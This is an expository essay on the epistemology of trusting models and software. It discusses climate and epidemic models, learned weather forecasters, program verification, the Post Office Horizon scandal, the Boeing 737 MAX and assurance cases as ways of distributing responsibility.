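Critics of adjusted models can point out that a good match with the past may come from errors that happen to cancel. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Greenhouse gases warm the planet, and particles from burning coal and oil cool it by reflecting sunlight. Imagine two models that agree that greenhouse gases have so far added 3 watts per square metre, but disagree about everything else:

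| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling effect of particles so far | 1 watt | 2 watts |
| Warming for each remaining watt | 0.5°C | 1°C |
| Past warming | (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1°C | (3 − 2) × 1 = 1°C |
| Future warming, with 5 watts from gases and clean air | 5 × 0.5 = 2.5°C | 5 × 1 = 5°C |

Both models match the past perfectly, yet one predicts twice as much future warming as the other. More years of the same kind of data might not reveal which is wrong. Agreement between several models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because many climate models share assumptions and code.

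Parker notes that a model can be adequate for a prediction because its errors are all small, or because large errors reliably offset one another. In the second case, trust depends on whether the errors will keep offsetting one another in the situations where people use the model. In the example, they stop doing so once the air becomes clean.

Scientists can look for this by testing a model under conditions that would upset the balance. The last ice age provided one test, and the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines in June 1991 provided another. The eruption threw millions of tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere. James Hansen and colleagues at NASA used a climate model to predict that the world would cool by about half a degree and then recover, and it did. They made the prediction before the cooling reached its peak, so they could not have tuned the model to match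 it.

Climate models have also done better than groundwater models at prediction. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues examined 17 projections of global temperature from models published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the warming that followed, and 14 did so once the researchers allowed for differences between the expected and actual amounts of greenhouse gases and other influences. This is good evidence for trusting the models on average global temperature, but much weaker evidence for trusting them on rainfall in a single valley, which depends on details that largely average out over the globe.

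### An epidemic model with 940 inputs

Epidemic models can rely less on physics, and they depend on how people will behave. CovidSim, a program from Imperial College London, simulates individuals who meet in households, schools, universities and workplaces. In March 2020 its results helped move the British government towards suppressing the coronavirus. The program has 940 input parameters, and nobody could know all their values at the time.

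The effect of small errors in such inputs can grow quickly. If each infected person infects 2.4 others, one case leads to about 6,300 new cases in the tenth round of infections. If each infects 2.6 others, one case leads to about 14,100. An 8 percent difference in the input more than doubles the result, unless immunity or new restrictions slow the spread first.

A team of computational scientists later measured how sensitive CovidSim was to its inputs. With advice from its developers, they chose 60 parameters to vary, and after trial runs they focused on the 19 that had the most effect. They gave each a range of plausible values and ran the program about 3,000 times for each of two scenarios. The inputs varied on average by 19.5 percent of their mean values. The predicted number of deaths varied by 61 percent in one scenario and 39 percent in the other, so the program magnified the uncertainty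 by factors of about three and two. Three parameters accounted for about half of the variation in one scenario and two-thirds in the other. They were the time before an infected person becomes infectious, the effect of social distancing, and the delay before people with symptoms isolate.

For the stricter scenario, the original report gave a single figure of 8,700 deaths. The team's average was nearly twice as high, with a small chance of five or six times the original figure. Even these wide ranges did not capture the actual number of British deaths well. The epidemic had apparently started earlier than the program assumed, and varying the 19 parameters could not make up for that. A range calculated from uncertain inputs covers only the uncertainty included in the calculation, so the model can be wrong by more than the range suggests.

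CovidSim's developers mainly argued that Britain would need several measures at once and that doing nothing would be disastrous. They did not claim to predict the number of deaths over the following months, but they estimated that about 510,000 people in Great Britain would die if nobody did anything. Even if that estimate was three times too high, 170,000 people would have died. The model was therefore a reasonable basis for deciding to act, though a poor one for estimating how many intensive-care beds a hospital would need in a particular month.

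### Forecasts learned from data

Machine-learned weather models make forecasts without a stated theory. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, takes in the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and calculates its state six hours from now. Repeating this 40 times gives a ten-day forecast. The program learned from 39 years of past weather, and nobody wrote the laws of motion for air into it. In tests, it was more accurate than the leading physics-based model, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on about 90 percent of 1,380 measures. Since February 2025, the Centre has used a machine-learned model of its own in everyday forecasting, alongside the physics-based one.

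Forecasters cannot say exactly which features and relations of the weather their models preserve, but they have an unusually good substitute for that knowledge. They can check every forecast against the actual weather within days, at thousands of places. A meteorologist can measure how accurate past forecasts of the next day's temperature in Paris were, in summer and winter, and has good reason to expect similar errors next week. As with any evidence from a record of success, the weakness is that future inputs may be different.

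Researchers demonstrated this weakness by retraining FourCastNet, a weather model, on data with no hurricanes or typhoons of categories 3 to 5. Its overall accuracy hardly changed, but it could not forecast category 5 storms properly. When the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean, the model had some success with them there, presumably because it had learned from storms elsewhere. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy would not have known that the model was unreliable for the most damaging storms.

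A physics-based model can fail on a record-breaking storm, but people have reason to expect it to work because the equations for moving air still hold when the wind is stronger than any on record. With a purely learned model, people need separate evidence that what it has learned also holds for such storms.

### Judging a model with other models

Another objection is that people compare a model with measurements, which also depend on models, rather than directly with the world. To estimate the Earth's average temperature, for example, scientists have to combine readings from unevenly spaced stations and correct for changes in instruments. GraphCast learned from records in which a physics-based program had filled the gaps between observations, so it may have learned some of that program's errors. If people judged both programs only against those records, they would not find these errors.

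*Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose* (Bokulich and Parker, 2021) accepts that data are representations and argues that people should judge data, like models, by whether they are adequate for a particular purpose. But *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* (Wallis, 2026) points out that in research on microbes, the people who produce data are often not the people who use them, and that this separation can prevent anyone from judging the data by the purpose they will serve.

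Most measurements do not depend on the model they are used to test, which weakens the objection. A rain gauge relies on assumptions about funnels and evaporation, but these are unrelated to the equations or training data of a weather program. If the program predicts 20 millimetres and the gauge collects 21, a shared mistake is unlikely to explain the agreement. People can check the gauge by pouring in a measured amount of water. As with proof checkers, these checks support each other even though any of them could be wrong, provided they do not all share the same weakness.

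### When fit can replace understanding

Someone can have good grounds for relying on a program she doesn't understand if she has good evidence of how accurate its answers are in situations like hers. That evidence can come from theory, from comparing the answers with the target, or from both. Comparisons have an advantage over studying the code because they test the program and the model together. A forecaster who finds that predicted temperatures are usually within 2 degrees of the measured ones does not have to check separately for bugs, as long as the program keeps running the same way.

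A model that rests on a good theory is not always the one that people can trust most. Much depends on how soon they would discover a mistake:

| Question | Main support for the answer | When would a mistake show? |
|---|---|---|
| When will the next solar eclipse begin? | Well-confirmed theory and long experience | On the day |
| How warm will it be tomorrow, according to a learned model? | Frequent comparison with real weather | Tomorrow |
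| How many people will die in a new epidemic? | An adjusted model and few similar cases | Within weeks or months |
| How much rain will one valley get in the 2080s? | Physics with adjusted approximations | Perhaps not for decades |

Physicists can explain far more of a climate model than of GraphCast, but a farmer has better grounds for trusting GraphCast's forecast for tomorrow than a climate model's projection of rainfall in her valley in the 2080s. Projections for the 2080s still need the physics, though, because nobody has data from that decade to learn from.

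A close fit with past data is not enough to justify trusting a model's predictions about the effects of an intervention. Suppose a program predicts next week's infections very accurately by continuing the trend of the last three weeks. It contains nothing about schools, so a minister cannot use it to find out what closing them would do. She needs a model that represents how children pass on the disease, and evidence that it gets the effect of closing schools about right.

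Understanding matters again when a program fails. The cyclist at the red light can tell that something is wrong without knowing about metal detectors, and so can the officer when the missiles do not arrive. But to prevent the next failure, someone has to know what the model left out. The people at Thule worked out that the moon was the cause, but according to Smith, their attempt to override the system then failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea cable, which their plans had not allowed for either.

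## Who answers for a system that no one person understands

The US Army had bounced radar signals off the moon in 1946, so many people could have told the designers of the Thule warning station how a moonrise might affect its radar, but apparently nobody asked them. An organization can fail even when its members together know enough to prevent the failure, if they never combine what they know. Anyone who relies on a system too large for one person to understand is relying on a group, and needs some reason to think that its members know enough between them and have combined that knowledge.

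### How partial knowledge adds up

In his 1995 book *Cognition in the Wild*, the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described a group that successfully combined what its members knew. On a US Navy ship near the coast, two sailors sighted landmarks and read out their bearings, a third wrote them down, and a fourth drew them as lines on a chart. Neither the sailors on deck nor the one drawing the lines could see both the landmarks and the chart. But three correct lines should cross at nearly the same point, so if they formed a large triangle, the crew knew that somebody had made a mistake.

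Logicians say that a group has *distributed knowledge* of a fact if the fact follows from what its members know between them. If Ann knows p, and Bob knows that p implies q, they have distributed knowledge of q, even if neither has ever thought of q. Two strangers who never meet can have distributed knowledge, so it is too weak to count as understanding. Someone who understands a system can usually explain why it does what it does and say what it would do if conditions changed. A group can do this only if questions reach the members who can answer them and somebody has studied how the parts affect each other. Ten teams may each understand their own part and still have 45 pairs of parts to think about. Contracts between the parts make this manageable if somebody compares them.

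The philosophers Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla argued in *Accountability and Values in Radically Collaborative Research* (2014) that some large scientific collaborations have no author who can vouch for the whole result, mainly because researchers have to make judgement calls that depend partly on which mistakes they most want to avoid. Suppose 50 hospitals count heart attacks for a study. In doubtful cases, doctors at some hospitals record a heart attack to avoid missing one, while doctors at others don't, to avoid false alarms. The published total mixes the two policies, and even the lead author may not know how many doubtful cases it includes.

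The total could still be accurate enough, and a separate study could support it even if nobody can vouch for every judgement in the first one. But if the doctors don't record their choices, nobody can later find out whether those choices explain a surprising result. A group therefore needs to write down its assumptions as well as its results.

### Proofs that nobody talks about

Mathematicians pool their knowledge less formally. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) describes how they decide whether to believe a new proof. A mathematician explains it to colleagues and, if they find it interesting, writes it up. Referees read it, and then a wider audience does. Readers who believe it restate it in their own terms, generalize it, use it in their own proofs and connect it with other fields. People come to believe a theorem that survives all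 this, although hardly anyone ever writes out a formal proof of it. The process is slow and can miss an error for years. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's faulty proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought that proofs about programs could never go through this process. Such proofs are long, shallow and dull, so nobody would read them, explain them to a friend or borrow ideas from them. Real programs also change constantly, and the three men saw no reason why a proof about one program should carry over to another that differed by a single line.

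De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and returns to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". The programmer would know that the program met its specification, but not what it would do outside its limits. He might also be tempted to leave out safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, had already written that they made no special provision for handling errors because they expected people to verify every Euclid program. De Millo and colleagues also predicted that no large real-life program would ever receive the "VERIFIED" message.

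The article has annoyed people ever since. Lipton (2019) reports in *A Polemical Overreach* that when Harry Lewis of Harvard was choosing papers for a collection of computer science classics, a colleague wanted him to leave the article out.

The article's central prediction was wrong. CompCert and seL4 are working systems with machine-checked proofs, and their developers have kept changing the code and updating the proofs for years. Paulson looked back at the article in 2025 and concluded that verification had succeeded where its critics thought it impossible. A community has also formed around machine-checked proofs in Mathlib, whose contributors read, generalize and reuse each other's formal theorems. They mostly discuss definitions, statements and methods, and rely on Lean to check the individual steps.

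A story in the article shows why that division of labour is sensible. An American group and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about the same object in topology. They exchanged proofs full of complicated calculations, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. A third group produced another proof that supported the Americans, and the Japanese group went back to rethink. A proof assistant would have rejected at least one of the two original proofs, which the groups had not managed to do by reading them.

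Two of the article's objections have lasted better. One is that the step from what people want to a formal specification is always informal. The other is that comparing a program with its specification is a weak check if programmers keep adjusting each to fit the other. For example, if a payroll program underpays night workers and a programmer changes the specification to match, a proof will show that the program meets its specification even though it still underpays them.

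The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied disputes about machine-checked proof for his 2001 book *Mechanizing Proof*, including one over VIPER, a microprocessor that a British defence laboratory designed in the 1980s for systems whose failure could kill people. The laboratory advertised a mathematical proof that the design was correct, but formal proofs covered only some of the steps between the specification and the circuits. A company that had licensed the technology sued the Ministry of Defence in 1991, partly over this claim. The company went into liquidation before a court could rule on what counted as a proof.

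MacKenzie concluded that mechanized proof still requires trust in human judgement. People have to decide which logic to use, which checker to trust and how much of a system a proof must cover. For example, a buyer who read that VIPER had a proof needed someone to tell her which steps the proof left out.

### An accounting system in court

In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its British branches. Faults in the software made money seem to be missing, and the Post Office demanded it from the subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran the branches. According to Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 of them of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015. Parliament passed an Act in May 2024 to quash such convictions. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*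 reports that the public inquiry found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them.

A fault discovered in 2015 shows how Horizon could report a loss that had not happened. A user at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen did not clear, so the user pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. Its records then showed £32,000 where there was £8,000, so £24,000 appeared to be missing. Fujitsu later counted 112 duplicates of this kind over five years, most of which somebody had noticed and corrected at the time.

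Together, the people involved knew a great deal about such faults. Subpostmasters knew how much cash they had counted. Helpline staff knew that branches were reporting shortfalls they couldn't explain, though many callers remember being told that nobody else had the problem. Fujitsu's engineers kept a log of known errors. Yet subpostmasters had to answer for the shortfalls, and they could not see the log or the program. *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025) reports the inquiry's finding that senior people at the Post Office should have known Horizon was faulty.

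English law made it harder for subpostmasters to defend themselves. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone using a computer record as evidence to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing this section. Since 2000, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains, courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless someone shows that it may not have been. If someone does, the side relying on the record has to prove that the computer was operating correctly.

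Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* notes that, in principle, a defendant needs little evidence to rebut the presumption. But the best evidence of Horizon's faults was in Fujitsu's records, and a subpostmaster could request it only if she knew what to ask for. Many subpostmasters pleaded guilty to lesser charges to avoid prison, so no court examined the software in their cases.

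Thimbleby's *Law reform driven by understanding computers* observes that the presumption speeds up litigation and lets courts avoid technical questions. It is also reasonable for some devices. Mason's *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) says the Law Commission reasoned from the example of breathalysers. A technician can check a breathalyser with a gas of known strength. Horizon had many layers of software, connected thousands of branches and changed repeatedly, so no single test could show that it had worked properly in a given branch on a given day.

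Even an accounting program that is nearly always right can be wrong in many of the cases that reach a court. Suppose 12,000 branches each produce an account every month, and the program creates a false shortfall in 1 account in 10,000. The expected number of false shortfalls in a year is

12,000 × 12 × 1/10,000 ≈ 14.

If 14 subpostmasters a year steal enough to cause a shortfall, the program will cause half of the unexplained shortfalls, even though it gets 99.99 percent of accounts right. The error rate over all cases is a poor guide to the error rate among the few that investigators pick out, as it is when police search a million faces.

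The government was slow to reconsider the presumption. Parallel Parliament's *Admissibility of Evidence* (2022) records a minister's answer that the government had no plans to review it, because it applied widely and defendants could rebut it. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change it. The ministry proposed that any reform should cover software-generated records, such as Horizon's accounts, but not text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings. In its announcement, it also raised the concern that having to prove every device reliable could delay trials.

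Campaigners then tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) describes an amendment that would set conditions for admitting computer evidence. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records a speaker in the House of Lords on 11 February calling the presumption "inaccurate, unsafe and far from future-proof". A version of the amendment debated on 10 March would let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Parallel Parliament also records a speaker in that debate pressing the minister to pursue the matter through the criminal and civil procedure rules, and complaining that an "absurdity" remained.

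No replacement for the presumption appears to have taken effect by early December 2026, and the ministry still promises on its call-for-evidence page to publish a summary of the responses "in due course". The March amendment would have kept routine cases quick, because a program's reliability would have needed proof only if someone disputed it. But it would not have helped a defendant who didn't realize that the program might be at fault. Even a defendant who did would have needed the supplier's error logs and an expert who could explain them to a jury.

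It is also still undecided who should answer for Horizon. In July, Williams (2026) said in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that the other five volumes of the inquiry's report were still some months from completion. He had begun writing to the people and organizations he expected to criticize. At the start of December, headlines collected in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News* reported that police were focusing on 15 suspects.

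### What different teams knew about the 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added a function called MCAS. When a sensor showed that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS tilted part of the tail to push the nose down. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly on two airliners, in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Both crashed, killing 346 people.

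The Indonesian investigators' final report (2019) and a report by a committee of the US House of Representatives (2020) describe how Boeing expanded MCAS. In the original design, MCAS acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It needed signs of both a steep angle and strong vertical acceleration, and it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. Boeing also dropped the acceleration requirement, so a single faulty angle sensor could now activate it.

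Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognize an unwanted movement of the tail and correct it within a few seconds. The House committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions by simulating the tail movement but not a failed sensor. A failed sensor would also have set off several alarms, as it did in both accidents, and pilots confused by alarms take longer to find the cause of a problem.

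In October 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from the United States and nine other authorities, reported on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved the aircraft. Some FAA staff knew about MCAS, but separate groups had each received only fragments of information, so it was hard for anyone to see what the function could do. In 2016 officials responsible for pilot training had agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual without knowing how much more powerful it had become.

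Here the group had distributed knowledge of the danger. One sensor could fail, a failed sensor could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, and a pilot might need more than ten seconds to respond, which could be too long. Together these facts imply that one faulty sensor could cause a crash, but the people approving the aircraft never had an analysis that combined them. The House committee blamed pressure to save time and money as well as poor communication, and accused Boeing of withholding important information from the regulator.

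A proof that the MCAS code met its specification would not have prevented the crashes, because the code did roughly what Boeing had asked for. Jackson's *A Direct Path To Dependable Software* cites MacKenzie's analysis of fatal accidents attributed to software, in which coding errors were among the causes of only 3 percent. Problems with requirements and with how people use programs were far more common.

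### Writing the argument down

An *assurance case* is a written argument that a system is good enough for a stated use. It divides a main claim into smaller claims, explains why these are enough to establish the main one, and supports each smaller claim with evidence, such as a proof, tests or measurements. Different specialists can then examine the parts they understand.

Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, wants certifiers to judge software by this kind of direct evidence instead of asking, as they often have, whether its developers followed an approved process. In 2001 a radiation therapy machine in Panama gave patients fatal overdoses even though American regulators had certified it. Jackson argues that nobody has enough data to show that following a particular process makes software dependable. Process still matters, because someone has to check that the evidence is about the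 right program. In 2003 voters used a different version of an electronic voting system from the one officials had certified.

Jackson thinks an independent certifier should be able to check a case with much less work than it took to build. The argument should have no gaps for the certifier to fill with her own expertise, and it should not claim more than the evidence supports. The developers should state any assumption they rely on but have not justified, so that it is clear who must deal with it. For example, they may assume that a compiler works because its producer has promised it does, or that nurses will follow a procedure because the hospital has agreed to train them.

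Jackson also wants the main claim to be about the world rather than the software. In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw. Its software allowed reverse thrust, which helps an aircraft slow down, only if the wheels were turning. The wheels slid on the water without turning, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. He suggests that if the requirement had been about whether the aircraft was on the ground, somebody might have asked whether turning wheels were a good enough sign of that.

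The tide program from earlier examples can show what a small case looks like. The main claim is that a ship with 50 centimetres to spare will not touch the bottom if it enters the harbour when the program indicates that there is enough water. The harbour master answers for this claim, which depends on four smaller ones:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| The program calculates the model's answer to within 1 cm | A machine-checked proof | The lead programmer |
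| The model is within 30 cm of the real water level when the wind is below 10 metres per second | Three years of tide-gauge readings | An oceanographer |
| The chart gives the depth of the channel to within 10 cm | Last spring's sonar survey | A surveyor |
| No ship relies on the program in a stronger wind | None | Nobody |

In light winds the errors add up to at most 1 + 30 + 10 = 41 centimetres, which is less than 50. But no one is responsible for the last row. The oceanographer stated the limit on the wind and may think her job is done. The programmer may never have heard of it, and the ships' pilots may assume that the program allows for wind. A ship could then run aground in a gale even though all three specialists were right about their own claims. The harbour master could have the programmer connect a wind gauge, so that the program gives no answer in strong winds, and make someone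 responsible for testing the gauge.

The harbour master has to answer for the step from the four smaller claims to the main one, though he does not need to follow the proof or the oceanography. No specialist's row covers that step. For example, a pilot might point out that a moving ship sits lower in shallow water, an effect called squat. If squat takes up another 20 centimetres, the total is 61 centimetres and the argument fails, even if every claim in the table is true.

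Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed a stricter form of assurance case called Assurance 2.0, want people to look for objections like this one, which they call *defeaters*. Their standard comes from epistemology, where a justification is *indefeasible* if no further truth would overturn it. Nobody can be certain of meeting it, because some relevant truths may be unknown, so in practice they ask that no known doubt would overturn the argument. The people responsible must record each doubt and either answer it or explain why the remaining risk is small enough to accept. Bloomfield and Rushby also want the smaller claims to logically imply the larger one wherever possible, which makes a missing claim easier to notice.

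This test would have helped with the 737 MAX, since the test pilot's ten seconds were a known reason to doubt a claim on which the safety analysis depended. It would have helped at Thule only if the designers had shown their argument to someone likely to think of the moon. A case therefore needs readers from outside the team that wrote it, including people who will use the system.

An assurance case can also be an empty exercise. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, an assurance case about safety, completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger that probably caused the fire. It had left about 40 percent of the hazards it listed unresolved. He thought many of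 the people involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe, because it had flown for more than 30 years.

A name beside every claim would not have been enough to prevent this. Koskinen demands that someone take informed responsibility for a result. Several people can meet that demand by each answering for a part, but only if each has the knowledge to judge the claim, access to the evidence, and the power to act on a doubt. The harbour surveyor, for example, needs the power to close the channel after a storm until she has measured it again.
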